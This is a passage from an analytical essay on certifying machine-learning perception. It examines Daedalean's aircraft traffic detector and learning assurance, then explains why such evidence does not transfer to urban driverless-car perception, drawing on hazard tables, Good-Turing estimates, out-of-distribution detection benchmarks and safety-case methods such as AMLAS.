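But a flight can be within every limit and still give the network a very difficult image. A dark helicopter barely stands out against a dark forest, even at noon in clear weather. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness and contrast separately in different parts of the image, to find regions where the network may be unable to detect anything. The limits also don't describe what the network might mistake for an aircraft. In one example from Cima and colleagues, a detector consistently identified traffic cones as helicopters.

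### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers develop conventional aviation software in a V-shaped process. They break the requirements down into smaller ones, write the code, and then test the parts and the whole against the requirements. One check is that the tests execute every line of code. A neural network would pass this check with almost any single image, because it performs the same calculations on every image.

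EASA and Daedalean therefore developed a W-shaped process, which forms the core of learning assurance. Its steps are:

1. Developers define the operating conditions, collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. They decide how to measure errors, which network designs to try and how to choose between them.
3. They train candidate networks and use the validation set to select one.
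4. They run the selected network on the test set to estimate its errors on new images and to study its failures.
5. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer.
6. They test the converted network, both alone and together with the tracking software.
7. They check independently that the data matched the requirements and that nobody used the test set for training.

The process is W-shaped because the developers build and verify the network twice, first on their own computers and then for the computer on the aircraft.

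The central claim of learning assurance is a bound on the network's average error. As Balduzzi and colleagues set it out, the following holds with a probability of more than 1 − δ:

*E*<sub>out</sub> < *E*<sub>in</sub> + ε

Here *E*<sub>in</sub> is the average error on the development data, and *E*<sub>out</sub> is the expected error on new inputs from the operating distribution, the mix of situations the system will meet in service. The generalisation margin ε shrinks as the dataset grows, and δ is the risk that the developers happened to collect a misleading dataset. For large networks, margins calculated from the training data and network size are usually too wide to be useful, so the separate test set is very important.

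The bound assumes that the developers drew their images independently from the operating distribution. A camera recording five images a second takes less than three hours to collect the 50,000 needed for a margin of one percentage point, but those images may show only one kind of weather and a dozen other aircraft.

Developers can reduce this problem by flying in many places. Scerri (2025) reports in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* that Daedalean divided the world into regions and was collecting data across Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. But no number of test flights can prove that the mixture matches the flights customers will make. Developers have to argue for this, for example from traffic statistics and how owners use their aircraft.

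The bound doesn't apply to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training and test data. Learning assurance therefore relies on a monitor that detects them in flight. The monitor can check height, time of day, brightness and contrast. It can also use a second network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it, because a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. Cima and colleagues ask developers to calculate how likely the monitor is to miss an unfamiliar input. This is reasonable but difficult, because developers can only test the monitor on unfamiliar inputs they have collected or imagined.

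### The hazard table and the choice of level C

In their hazard table, Cima and colleagues classify an unreported loss of detection with another aircraft on a collision course as hazardous with a pilot on board and catastrophic without one, even though the network and its errors can be identical. For the autonomous aircraft, they assume that neither air traffic control nor another avoidance system will help.

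Their table also covers misleading output. If the pilot's version gives wrong information without warning and no other aircraft is on a collision course, the failure is major. On an autonomous aircraft, misleading detections are catastrophic in every phase of flight, because the aircraft might dive to avoid something that isn't there and hit the ground. The developers therefore can't make the autonomous version safe just by lowering the detection threshold, because the system would miss fewer aircraft but make more false detections, and both failures are catastrophic.

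The milder ratings for the pilot's version depend on pilots staying attentive, but Daedalean's product page *Visual traffic detection* advertises the system as "more attentive and reliable than human vision". A pilot who believes this has good reason to look out less, and some very likely will. The developer therefore needs evidence about how pilots behave with the system, which no test of the network can provide.

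The public version of the report by Cima and colleagues omits both the fault tree and the assignment of development assurance levels. These levels run from A, the strictest, to E and determine how rigorously developers must specify, review and test software. In a brochure, Daedalean assigns level C to the pilot's aid and up to level A to a future autonomous system.

FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), the American guidance for small aeroplanes, helps to explain the aim of level C. Heavier aeroplanes have fewer fatal accidents per hour, so the guidance holds them to stricter limits. It also distinguishes between primary systems and secondary ones, which back up another system. For hazardous failures, it gives these values:

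| Class of aeroplane | Permitted rate per flight hour | Level for a primary system | Level for a secondary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: one piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | C | D |
| II: several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁶ | C | C |
| III: over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁷ | C | C |
| IV: commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻⁷ | B | C |

Cima and colleagues name Class IV for the aeroplane version of their detector. In that class, level C is enough for a hazardous failure only if the detector counts as a secondary system, while in the lighter classes it is enough even for a primary system. The developers could plausibly present the detector as secondary because it supplements other traffic equipment, but it is unclear from the public documents whether they did. For a catastrophic failure, Class IV requires level A for a primary system, which fits the plans for autonomous flight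 in the brochure.

According to a note to the FAA's table, a secondary system may not have to meet the probability goals. If regulators apply this to the traffic detector, they could approve it on the basis of a sufficiently rigorous development process, without a demonstrated failure rate. The same guidance says that certification flights are too small a sample to establish probability values. Applicants must instead find and correct the cause of every failure in these flights.

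### How far the developer's figures go

Daedalean claims on its product page, in figures from April 2023, that the system tracks more than 95% of intruders (other aircraft nearby) with less than one false alarm per hour. According to a listing on SourceHere, the company has tested the helicopter version in more than 1,200 hours of flight.

The most lenient target in the table is 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the 1,200 hours had passed without a dangerous failure, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one failure in 400 hours, which is 250 times the target. The support may be weaker than that, because the listing doesn't state that the flights were free of failures or that the software stayed the same throughout.

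The claim about intruders is much easier to test. Tracking 59 intruders in a row without a miss would support "more than 95%" with 95% confidence, and a few hundred encounters would be enough if the system missed some of them. But this claim is far weaker than a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Suppose the system misses 5% of intruders and an aircraft on a collision course appears once in 100 flight hours. The system would miss such an aircraft 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, fifty times as often as the target permits. At that miss rate, it would meet the target only if aircraft on a collision course appeared no more than once in 5,000 hours.

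The developer could object that this calculation treats every missed aircraft as a failure. The published hazard table has no separate entry for a single missed aircraft. If the specification only requires the system to find 95% of intruders, missing the other 5% is within specification, and the target applies only to malfunctions such as a frozen computer. The target would then be much easier to meet, but it would no longer cover the error that matters most to the pilot. Someone would have to argue separately that missing one intruder in twenty is acceptable.

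The hazard table rates a missed aircraft as hazardous when there is a pilot, and catastrophic in the autonomous version, because the pilot may see an aircraft that the camera misses. If the developers also multiplied the failure rate by the pilot's chance of missing the aircraft, they would count the same protection twice.

The case for the system is stronger when it is compared with flying without it. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the windscreen, so it is hard for pilots to notice. A network that examines single images doesn't depend on movement, so it may find many of the aircraft that pilots overlook. A pilot's aid that misses 5% of intruders can still prevent collisions, provided that pilots don't look out less because of it. This is a sound reason to install the system even without a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

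An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to compare with or fall back on. If its detection system raised one false alarm an hour, the aircraft could meet a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour only if at most one false alarm in a billion led to a catastrophic manoeuvre. Other sensors and rules for avoidance manoeuvres would have to provide nearly all of the protection against such manoeuvres.

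The 95% figure also means little without a distance and a description of the intruders. According to Daedalean's page, detection range depends on the type and size of the other aircraft, and the page distinguishes slow or small ones, such as gliders, from medium and fast ones. A detector could have an excellent tracking rate and still find fast aircraft too late for the pilot to turn.

### Certification so far

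The approval has taken much longer than the developer expected. Avidyne, the American avionics maker that developed the fixed-wing version with Daedalean, applied to the FAA in December 2021, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*. The brochure that mentions level C announced a 2023 launch. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported an expected date of early 2025. In the summer of 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* gave the expected date as the end of that year, as did Daedalean's chief executive in his interview with Scerri.

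By then the system had passed two of the regulators' four audits, and AOPA reported that the third was due to begin that summer. The first two audits usually cover the plans and the development work, the third covers the verification results, and the fourth is a final review. The audits the company is known to have passed therefore came before regulators examined most of the evidence that the network performs as required.

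On 5 January 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported that Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, had completed its purchase of Daedalean for about $225 million. Destinus said the civil work would continue alongside new military uses, such as missile sensors and navigation without satellites. The article calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in one place and "certifiable" in another, but it names no approval of the traffic detector, and none appears to have followed by October 2026.

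The project has so far produced a process that the developer and two regulators could work with, and has tried it on a real product up to the second audit. This is a considerable advance, because regulators previously had no established way to examine a trained network. But it is too early to cite the detector as a certified system, and even approval at level C wouldn't mean that anyone had demonstrated its failure rate by testing.

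### The runway-landing study

Daedalean and the FAA tested the camera system for runway landings in Florida in March 2021. One network finds the runway in the image, and another locates its edges and corners. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from these and the runway's known width. The system's operating limits are even narrower than the traffic detector's. It gives guidance only between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, when visibility is at least 4 kilometres, the sun is at least 5 degrees above the horizon and the runway has a hard surface with clearly visible markings.

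Balduzzi and colleagues report results for both runways in the network's training data and runways outside it. The table covers the first flight, which took place in daylight and clear weather.

| Runway | Earlier approaches in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian, runway 10 | 25 | Good guidance on four approaches, but the system lost the runway for a few seconds during deliberately abrupt manoeuvres |
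| Vero Beach, runway 12L | 0 | Good guidance on two of four approaches and none on the other two |
| Orlando Melbourne, runway 9L | 4 | Good guidance on a steep final approach |

On the first approach, the system began giving guidance at about 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS path most of the way. The researchers assumed that the GPS position could be off by 10 metres, and at the end of the guided section 10 metres in height correspond to almost 0.4 degrees on their glide slope scale. GPS was therefore too coarse a reference to show whether the camera system was more accurate than that.

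The two failures at Vero Beach occurred because the airport has parallel runways, and the system detected more than one and couldn't identify the right one. It detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance, which is a safe response with a pilot on board. The developers plan to let the pilot choose the runway. Two failures in four approaches are too little data for a useful estimate of the failure rate on unfamiliar runways, which could be anywhere from 7% to 93% at 95% confidence, but they revealed a fault that the developers could correct.

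Other errors would have been harder to foresee. While the aircraft was flying between airports, the system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, with the bridges as its ends. The monitor for unfamiliar images was switched off during the tests because the developers hadn't finished it, so the flights don't show whether it would have caught the mistake.

The second flight began before sunset, with severe glare on the first approaches and fading light on the later ones. FAA pilots noted that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure of at most five milliseconds, so its images were darker than what the pilots saw. On the final landing, in light well below the operating limits, the system found no runway and gave no guidance.

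## Why a narrow result does not carry over to a broad domain

Suppose that regulators approve Daedalean's traffic detector. A developer of driverless cars could then argue as follows:

1. Engineers can assure a learned detector in a narrow task, such as finding aircraft in the sky.
2. Perception on a city street is the same kind of function, since a network again turns images into statements about what is present and where.
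3. Nothing in the assurance depends on the task being narrow.
4. Engineers can therefore assure perception on a city street in the same way.

The first premise is stronger than the evidence supports, because the detector doesn't appear to have any approval yet. The second is true in the mathematical sense, and the two systems may use the same network design. The third looks plausible because much of learning assurance carries over. Developers of a pedestrian detector can collect and label images, keep a separate test set and have someone check that nobody trained on it. The theorem that bounds the average error also holds for any task.

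But a theorem and the safety analysis built around it only help if their assumptions hold. The assurance of the aircraft detector relies on six conditions.

| Condition | What the assurance uses it for |
|---|---|
| Engineers can list the operating conditions | Setting limits on use and planning the data collection |
| They can define the objects | Labelling images and counting errors |
| The test data come from the real operating distribution | Bounding the average error on new images |
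| A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs | Dealing with images that the bound doesn't cover |
| An independent barrier remains, such as a pilot | Justifying a milder hazard class |
| Engineers know the rate of dangerous encounters | Converting misses per encounter into failures per hour |

Aircraft detection meets some of these conditions only partly, so it differs from perception on a street in degree, but the difference can be large. For example, a man in a bear costume might be handing out leaflets on a street corner, standing behind a bus shelter so that the camera of an approaching car records only a furry arm and one leg. A poster on the side of the shelter shows a life-size photograph of a woman. A human driver would ignore the poster and slow down for the man.

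### Listing the conditions and defining the objects

The aircraft detector's short list of limits omits some relevant factors, such as the contrast between a helicopter and the forest behind it, but engineers can name these factors and fly out to record examples.

On a street, the number of combinations grows too quickly for this. If a scene in the sky is described by four factors, such as light, background, type of aircraft and distance, and each has five possible values, there are 625 combinations. If a street scene needs twelve such factors, there are about 244 million. Many of these combinations never occur or make no difference to the network, but nobody knows which ones.

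Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, make the same point about a single road junction. Engineers can describe its lanes, signs and traffic, but a camera's output also depends on the colour and texture of everything in view, which can vary in practically infinite ways. The researchers, who work for the car supplier Bosch, conclude that any description of the domain can only be coarse. They advise developers to record in many real conditions, so that the data also contain details that nobody specified. This is sensible, but developers still have no complete list to check the dataset against.

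A detector that warns of nearby aircraft can work with a loose definition of its objects. Almost anything large enough to notice in the air nearby is worth avoiding, so a warning is still useful if the detector calls a glider a small aeroplane. A car, by contrast, constantly passes close to things it can ignore, such as posters, litter, steam and shop-window dummies. It will keep braking unnecessarily if it treats everything it can't identify as a person, but it may hit someone in a bear costume if it ignores those things. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as a person. The measured error rate depends on that definition and on how the people who label the images apply it to a furry arm, a reflection in a window or someone sitting in a parked car.

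*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. People might intend the system not to endanger anyone on the street, but the specification needs terms that engineers can test. A requirement to "detect pedestrians over 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 40 metres" is testable, but it doesn't cover a crouching child.

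Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The environment is too complex to describe fully and keeps changing. The system is so complex that its behaviour is hard to predict. It also takes over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation, so its specification must cover what a driver would have worked out on the spot.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning moves the gap without closing it. Developers can train the network on examples instead of writing a definition, but they then have to show that the network learned what they meant, without the specification they would normally check it against. The gap exists in aviation too, but "find other aircraft early enough to avoid them" comes fairly close to a complete statement of what people want from the detector.

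In March 2018, an experimental automated car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, a sight no driver would find puzzling. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* reports that the system failed to recognise the pedestrian, kept changing its classification and lost information about the person's path. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. The accident shows that a car's sensors can register an object without the software treating it as something to avoid. It doesn't show how often today's systems fail, because perception has improved a great deal since 2018.

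Ryan and McDermid argue more generally that people describe an operational domain by what they themselves find difficult, such as fog, rain and darkness. A network processes arrays of numbers, and it may cope well with fog but fail on something that no person would notice. In one of their examples, the object detector YOLOv5 mistakes street art on a building for a bus. They worry that developers who test thoroughly against the human description will become falsely confident. They propose probing the trained network to find out where it works, but are unsure whether this is feasible.

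This mismatch also affects aircraft detection, where the detector identified traffic cones as helicopters. But a traffic cone will rarely appear large enough to matter from an aircraft more than 300 feet above the ground, while a car passes thousands of painted, printed and reflecting surfaces a day.

Written requirements can also become outdated as the software changes. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception for cars. They report that documents often no longer match what the system does after retraining, and that updates arrive faster than engineers can validate them. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common this is, and better record-keeping would solve part of the problem. However, new capabilities, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, also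 create requirements that nobody has written down, such as how early the prediction must come.

### Situations missing from the data

Developers of the aircraft detector can judge how well their test data represent real use by comparing their flights with their customers' flights by region, season, light and type of traffic. For a car's perception system, the test data can match real use on every factor the developers thought to compare and still lack cases they didn't think of, such as a person in a bear costume.

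They can, however, estimate how much is missing. Suppose they sort 10,000 logged situations into types, and 50 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next situation belongs to a new type is

50 / 10,000 = 0.5%.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains the reasoning. If the developers take each situation out of the log in turn and check whether its type still occurs among the other 9,999, the type will be missing in exactly 50 cases, because 50 situations were the only ones of their type. So 50 of the 10,000 situations would have been new to a log containing all the others.

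If half a percent of situations are of a new type and the car meets 20 situations an hour, it will meet a new type every ten hours on average. To keep dangerous failures in new situations below 10⁻⁷ per hour, it can fail dangerously in at most one in a million of them, and the developers have no test results for any of them. They could instead try to show that new types are themselves rarer than 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the 3/λ rule, this would take thirty million hours without a new type, as many as a direct test of the failure rate would take.

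The estimate also assumes that situations are independent. If a fleet passes the same carnival float ten times in one afternoon, the float no longer counts as a type seen once, so the estimate falls, even though the next carnival will have different floats.

Another mistake is to recalculate the estimate every week and stop testing as soon as it is low enough, because it will sometimes be low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper bound that remains valid however often developers check it. It bounds the probability of a new kind of failure, which is more useful for safety than the probability of a new situation. In tests on records of AI coding agents, it was tighter than bounds from simple uses of Good–Turing.

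The basic method requires test cases drawn from the conditions of real use, independently of one another. Li and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from a different distribution, provided that developers know how the two distributions differ, which is hard to know for a city street. The method also requires someone to notice each failure. If the detector misses the man in the bear costume and he stays where he is, the log may contain no sign of the error.

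The result depends heavily on the definition of a type. A log of city driving contains thousands of examples of "pedestrian near the road", but perhaps only one of "person in costume, half hidden, at dusk". If the types are so narrow that no two situations share one, every type occurs once and the estimate is 100%.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this effect in data from motion sensors worn on the body. When they split 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 types, and a larger share of the data fell into types with too few examples. With an even finer division, types with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95% of the probability. Each of their movement datasets had fewer than 2,000 short recordings, so the 95% figure can't be applied to driving. In any domain, though, coarse types make coverage look better than it is. Ideally,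 the network would perform about equally well on all situations of the same type. To define such types, developers would have to know what makes an image difficult for the network, which Ryan and McDermid hope to find by probing it.

How much further testing helps depends on how the missing probability is divided among types of situation. Suppose dangerous situations make up 1% of all situations. If there are ten dangerous types, each with a probability of one in a thousand, developers will soon find and fix them all. If there are a million types, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, fixing a hundred of them removes only a ten-thousandth of that 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a "heavy tail", finding enough of the unknown hazards may be unaffordable, even if the car handles all the known ones.

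Counting surprises during road tests is a simpler way to apply the same idea. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a blog post on self-driving cars, recommends tracking how often the car meets something its designers hadn't considered, and deploying it only when such surprises are acceptably rare. A safety driver's intervention doesn't automatically count as a surprise, since the cause may be an ordinary software bug. The measure works only if testers look for surprises, including harmless ones. If the rate rises, the software may have become worse or the streets may have changed.

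Streets change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new road sign that requires cars to stop, which the network has never encountered. Burton and colleagues expect new forms of city transport to appear. A log recorded before such changes can't contain them, however carefully the developers sampled it.

More data of the same kind doesn't always help. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) distinguishes between an inaccurate model and one that lacks something relevant altogether. It calls the second problem "ontological uncertainty". For example, engineers who don't know how often people in costume appear can count them, but they may never start counting if their categories have no place for such people.

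### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Gaps in the data would matter much less if a monitor could detect every unfamiliar object, because the car could then slow down or stop. But developers of ordinary detectors label only the objects of interest in the training images, and the network learns to treat everything else as background. If no training image has a label for a mattress, the network learns to ignore mattresses as it ignores the road surface.

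Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained a detector on ordinary street objects and tested it on three sets of real photographs containing unfamiliar ones. They counted any box the detector drew around an unfamiliar object as a detection, whatever its label. They then trained another version with a separate category for unknown objects, using street images to which an image generator had added unusual objects.

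| Test set | Unfamiliar objects | Ordinary detector: found | False detections | With inserted objects: found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% | 144 | 85.2% | 471 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% | 3,932 | 64.6% | 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% | 6,772 | 57.3% | 1,222 |

The new training greatly improved results on isolated obstacles on the road and only slightly reduced accuracy on known objects. On RoadAnomaly, it removed most of the false detections but didn't find more objects. RoadAnomaly's photographs come from the web instead of a car's camera, and some show dense groups such as a flock of sheep, whereas the training images contained at most three inserted objects. The improved detector still missed 15% of the objects in its best test and 43% in its worst.

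These percentages refer to single images. A car takes many images of an obstacle as it approaches and may have other sensors, but the gap to a numerical target is still large. If an unfamiliar obstacle lies in the car's lane once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses 15% of such obstacles, it misses 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 1,500 times a target of 10⁻⁷. The later images and other sensors would have to catch all but one in 1,500 of the missed obstacles, but a low sun or an odd shape may cause the detector to miss the same obstacle in image after image.

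Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list things that are unusual in a street scene, and took the inserted objects from that list. They note that this kind of training works less well when the real objects don't resemble the inserted ones. The developers again depend on a list that nobody can complete, although a network trained on a varied list may generalise well beyond it.

Published scores can leave out the objects that a detector misses. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used benchmark for testing how well detectors handle unfamiliar objects. The benchmark scores only the boxes that a detector draws. On one set of images with unfamiliar objects, a detector trained on street scenes drew no box in 59% of the images, and those images had no effect on its score. A detector can therefore score well on this benchmark while overlooking most of the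 unfamiliar objects. The 59% isn't an estimate of what a car would miss in traffic, because most of those images probably look nothing like a street.

A new benchmark also counts the objects that detectors ignore. Detectors more often overlooked unknown objects that were very different from known ones, and more often mistook similar ones for known objects. A detector could make either error with the man in the bear costume. If the network classifies him as an animal, the car may still brake, but its software may predict his movements wrongly.

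A monitor can also react too often. At five images a second, a monitor that wrongly reports one familiar image in 10,000 as unfamiliar raises nearly two false alarms an hour. A pilot can often dismiss a false alarm with a glance, but stopping for each one on a busy road would be dangerous. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes example scenes in which two earlier methods mark ordinary tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects. The paper's own method avoids this and still detects armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats, so the technology is improving.

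### The missing pilot and the unknown encounter rate

A driverless car corresponds to the aircraft without a pilot, where the target for an unreported loss of detection is a hundred times stricter than with one. Burton and colleagues point out that without a driver, the specification must cover what the car should do in every situation, including those where it can't reach a completely safe state.

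Other sensors can replace some of what a human driver contributes. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can establish that the woman on the poster is flat. But the shelter also blocks the laser light, so adding a lidar reveals little more of the man. A careful driver would slow down near the bus stop, and developers can program a car to do the same. This is a useful safeguard because the software only has to recognise the shelter, which is much easier than recognising the man.

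A human on board isn't always a strong barrier either. The test car in Tempe had a safety driver, but the driver was distracted and the system gave no warning.

The permitted miss rate also depends on how often dangerous encounters occur. If a pedestrian steps into a car's path once in ten hours, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the detector to miss one such pedestrian in a million, compared with one in 100,000 in the earlier aircraft example. Near a school, where pedestrians step out more often, the permitted miss rate is even lower.

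Engineers can use air traffic records to estimate how often aircraft will meet dangerous situations, and a pilot is unlikely to fly differently because a nearby aircraft carries a camera. Developers of cars can measure this rate on recordings of human driving, but it may change once their own cars are on the road. A more cautious car will meet fewer dangerous situations. However, Burton and colleagues expect people to adapt to automated vehicles, and pedestrians who learn that these cars always stop may step out in front of them more often.

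### Dividing the domain

A developer might reply that a broad domain is just a collection of narrow ones. Engineers could divide city driving into dry daylight, rain, night and snow, each on several types of street, and assure the network for each combination. This would expose weak spots that a good average hides, and the developer could start service in the conditions with the best evidence and add others later.

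But each part needs its own evidence. If there are 100 parts and the failure rate must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour in every one, testing takes thirty million failure-free hours for each, or three billion in total. Developers could reduce the total by applying results from one part to another, for example from one residential district to the next. They would then need a reason to believe that the difference doesn't affect the network's performance, which is the transfer problem on a smaller scale. Such a reason may be easy to find for two similar districts.

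The car must also detect which part of the domain it is in. Suppose the network fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours in unapproved conditions, and the car spends 0.1% of its time in such conditions without detecting this. Those failures alone average 10⁻⁶ per hour of driving, ten times a target of 10⁻⁷. The car can easily check its location against a map, but light rain that is turning into heavy rain is harder to classify.

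The most serious limitation is that developers can divide the domain only by features they can name and measure, such as weather and type of street. The man in the bear costume may appear by day or by night, in dry weather or in rain. However finely developers divide the city, they cannot list every object that might appear in each part.

### Restricting the domain

Keeping the car out of difficult conditions is more effective. Burton and colleagues contrast automated driving on motorways with automated driving in cities. The motorway systems work only on certain stretches and in limited weather, and they don't overtake. A human driver must be ready to take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its domain. These restrictions bring the car's conditions much closer to those of the aircraft detector. Motorways normally have no pedestrians or crossing traffic, the system has fewer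 kinds of object to recognise, and the driver can still act as a barrier if there is enough time to react.

On a motorway, developers can also make some progress on completeness. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats scenario categories like a set of collectible cards, where a common card is less likely to be missing as the collector opens more packets. A large enough dataset likewise contains, at a chosen level of confidence, every category that occurs more often than a stated frequency. For example, about 30,000 independently recorded scenarios will include a one-in-10,000 category at least once with 95% confidence.

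A result for common categories of object does not extend to rarer ones. On a motorway, there may be few rare categories, and engineers can argue that they contribute little to the risk. In a city, there may be so many that together they contribute more than the common ones. Even a motorway has some, such as a mattress in the fast lane, which a car at motorway speed has to detect from far away.

In cities, the usual restriction is to a limited area with detailed maps. This fixes the streets, junctions and traffic light positions, but unusual events such as a carnival can still happen there. In a case like the man behind the shelter, lower speed helps more than a map. With half a second's delay and firm braking, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and only about two metres from 10 km/h. A slow shuttle can therefore still stop if it detects him much later, when he is more likely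 to be in full view.

Burton and colleagues note that every such restriction removes part of what the system was meant to do. A shuttle limited to walking pace, for example, may have a convincing safety argument but attract few passengers. The low rate of injury crashes among robotaxis shows that useful urban service is possible within a restricted area, but nobody had that evidence when the services launched.

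### Training on broader data

Much larger and more varied training data could make unfamiliar objects rarer. Open-vocabulary detectors, for example, learn from images paired with text and can search for objects that a user describes in words. They can find many objects that a car's developers never collected images of.

Ilyas and colleagues compare such a detector with an older method that looks for regions where a network is uncertain. Average precision summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are wrong. A perfect score is 100%.

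| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for regions of uncertainty | 11.6% | 17.5% | 24.3% |
| Open-vocabulary detector without special training | 77.6% | 33.3% | 33.4% |
| Open-vocabulary detector trained with inserted objects | 85.1% | 37.3% | 55.8% |

Broad training improved results greatly on RoadObstacle, which consists of small obstacles on the road ahead, and less on the other two sets. Special training improved them further. But an open-vocabulary detector depends on the words it is given, and as Ilyas and colleagues remark, nobody knows in advance what an unknown object will be. The word "person" may or may not be enough to detect the man in the bear costume. A general term such as "obstacle" covers more, but the system again has to classify the poster as an obstacle or not.

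Broad training may well make a car safer, perhaps by a large factor, but it helps less in showing that the car is safe, and in some ways makes that harder. If developers don't know which images a model was trained on, they can't be sure that a test image is new to it. The RoadAnomaly photographs come from the web, so the training data of a model trained on web images may have included some of them. Developers also find it harder to identify which inputs are unfamiliar to the model, and so to test a monitor meant to detect them. The same difficulties arise for vision-language models that drive a car directly. A developer who replaces a small detector with a large model can measure the drop in average error on the available tests, but still needs to know how often the car will encounter something on which the model fails.

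## What a safety case for perception argues, step by step

Developers who can't measure how often a detector will fail dangerously may still have good reasons to think it rarely will. A safety case sets out these reasons so other people can check them.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts that support the claim. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Here, the rule might be that a detector that found 99% of pedestrians in a representative test will also find about 99% of them in service. Most claims are too broad for any single piece of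 evidence, so developers divide them into smaller claims until a test, an analysis or a review can support each one.

A claim also needs a context, which states where and how the system will operate. The same detector may be safe in a shuttle at walking pace and dangerous in a car at 70 km/h. Developers often draw the whole structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions. Critics can go straight to the assumptions, which the developers have taken for granted.

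Salay and colleagues follow the computer scientist John Rushby in asking that every step of the argument be deductive except the lowest ones, where evidence supports a claim. In a deductive step, the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Uncertain generalisations, such as predicting future performance from a test, then occur only in the lowest steps, which makes them easier to find. The rule also exposes gaps, because developers can't go from "we have dealt with these five errors" to "no perception error will cause a crash" without supporting a separate claim that no other error can cause one.

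### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety case alongside the learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, which developers fill in with the details of their own system.

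In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied the method to SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and published the full safety case with the software and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its operational domain is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

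When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules check whether the result is plausible (for example, that the pedestrian is on the ground). If both checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

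The engineers held a workshop to analyse the hazards and found two. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the engineers called ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. The engineers therefore required that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

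The evidence for this step is the workshop records, which show that competent people looked for hazards, but not that they found them all. The rating for a missed pedestrian also assumes an attentive driver, much as the hazard table for the aircraft camera assumes an attentive pilot.

The engineers then required the detector to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and to miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. The 93% comes from an example in the original AMLAS guidance. They checked that SMIRK could reach this accuracy and that the system worked with it in tests, but they didn't derive the figure from a tolerable number of accidents.

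Paterson and colleagues describe how such a derivation could work for a stop-sign detector. Developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide this by the number of signs on the route to get the permitted probability of missing a single sign. Since the camera takes many images of each sign, they also need to know how many correct detections the driving software requires before it stops the car.

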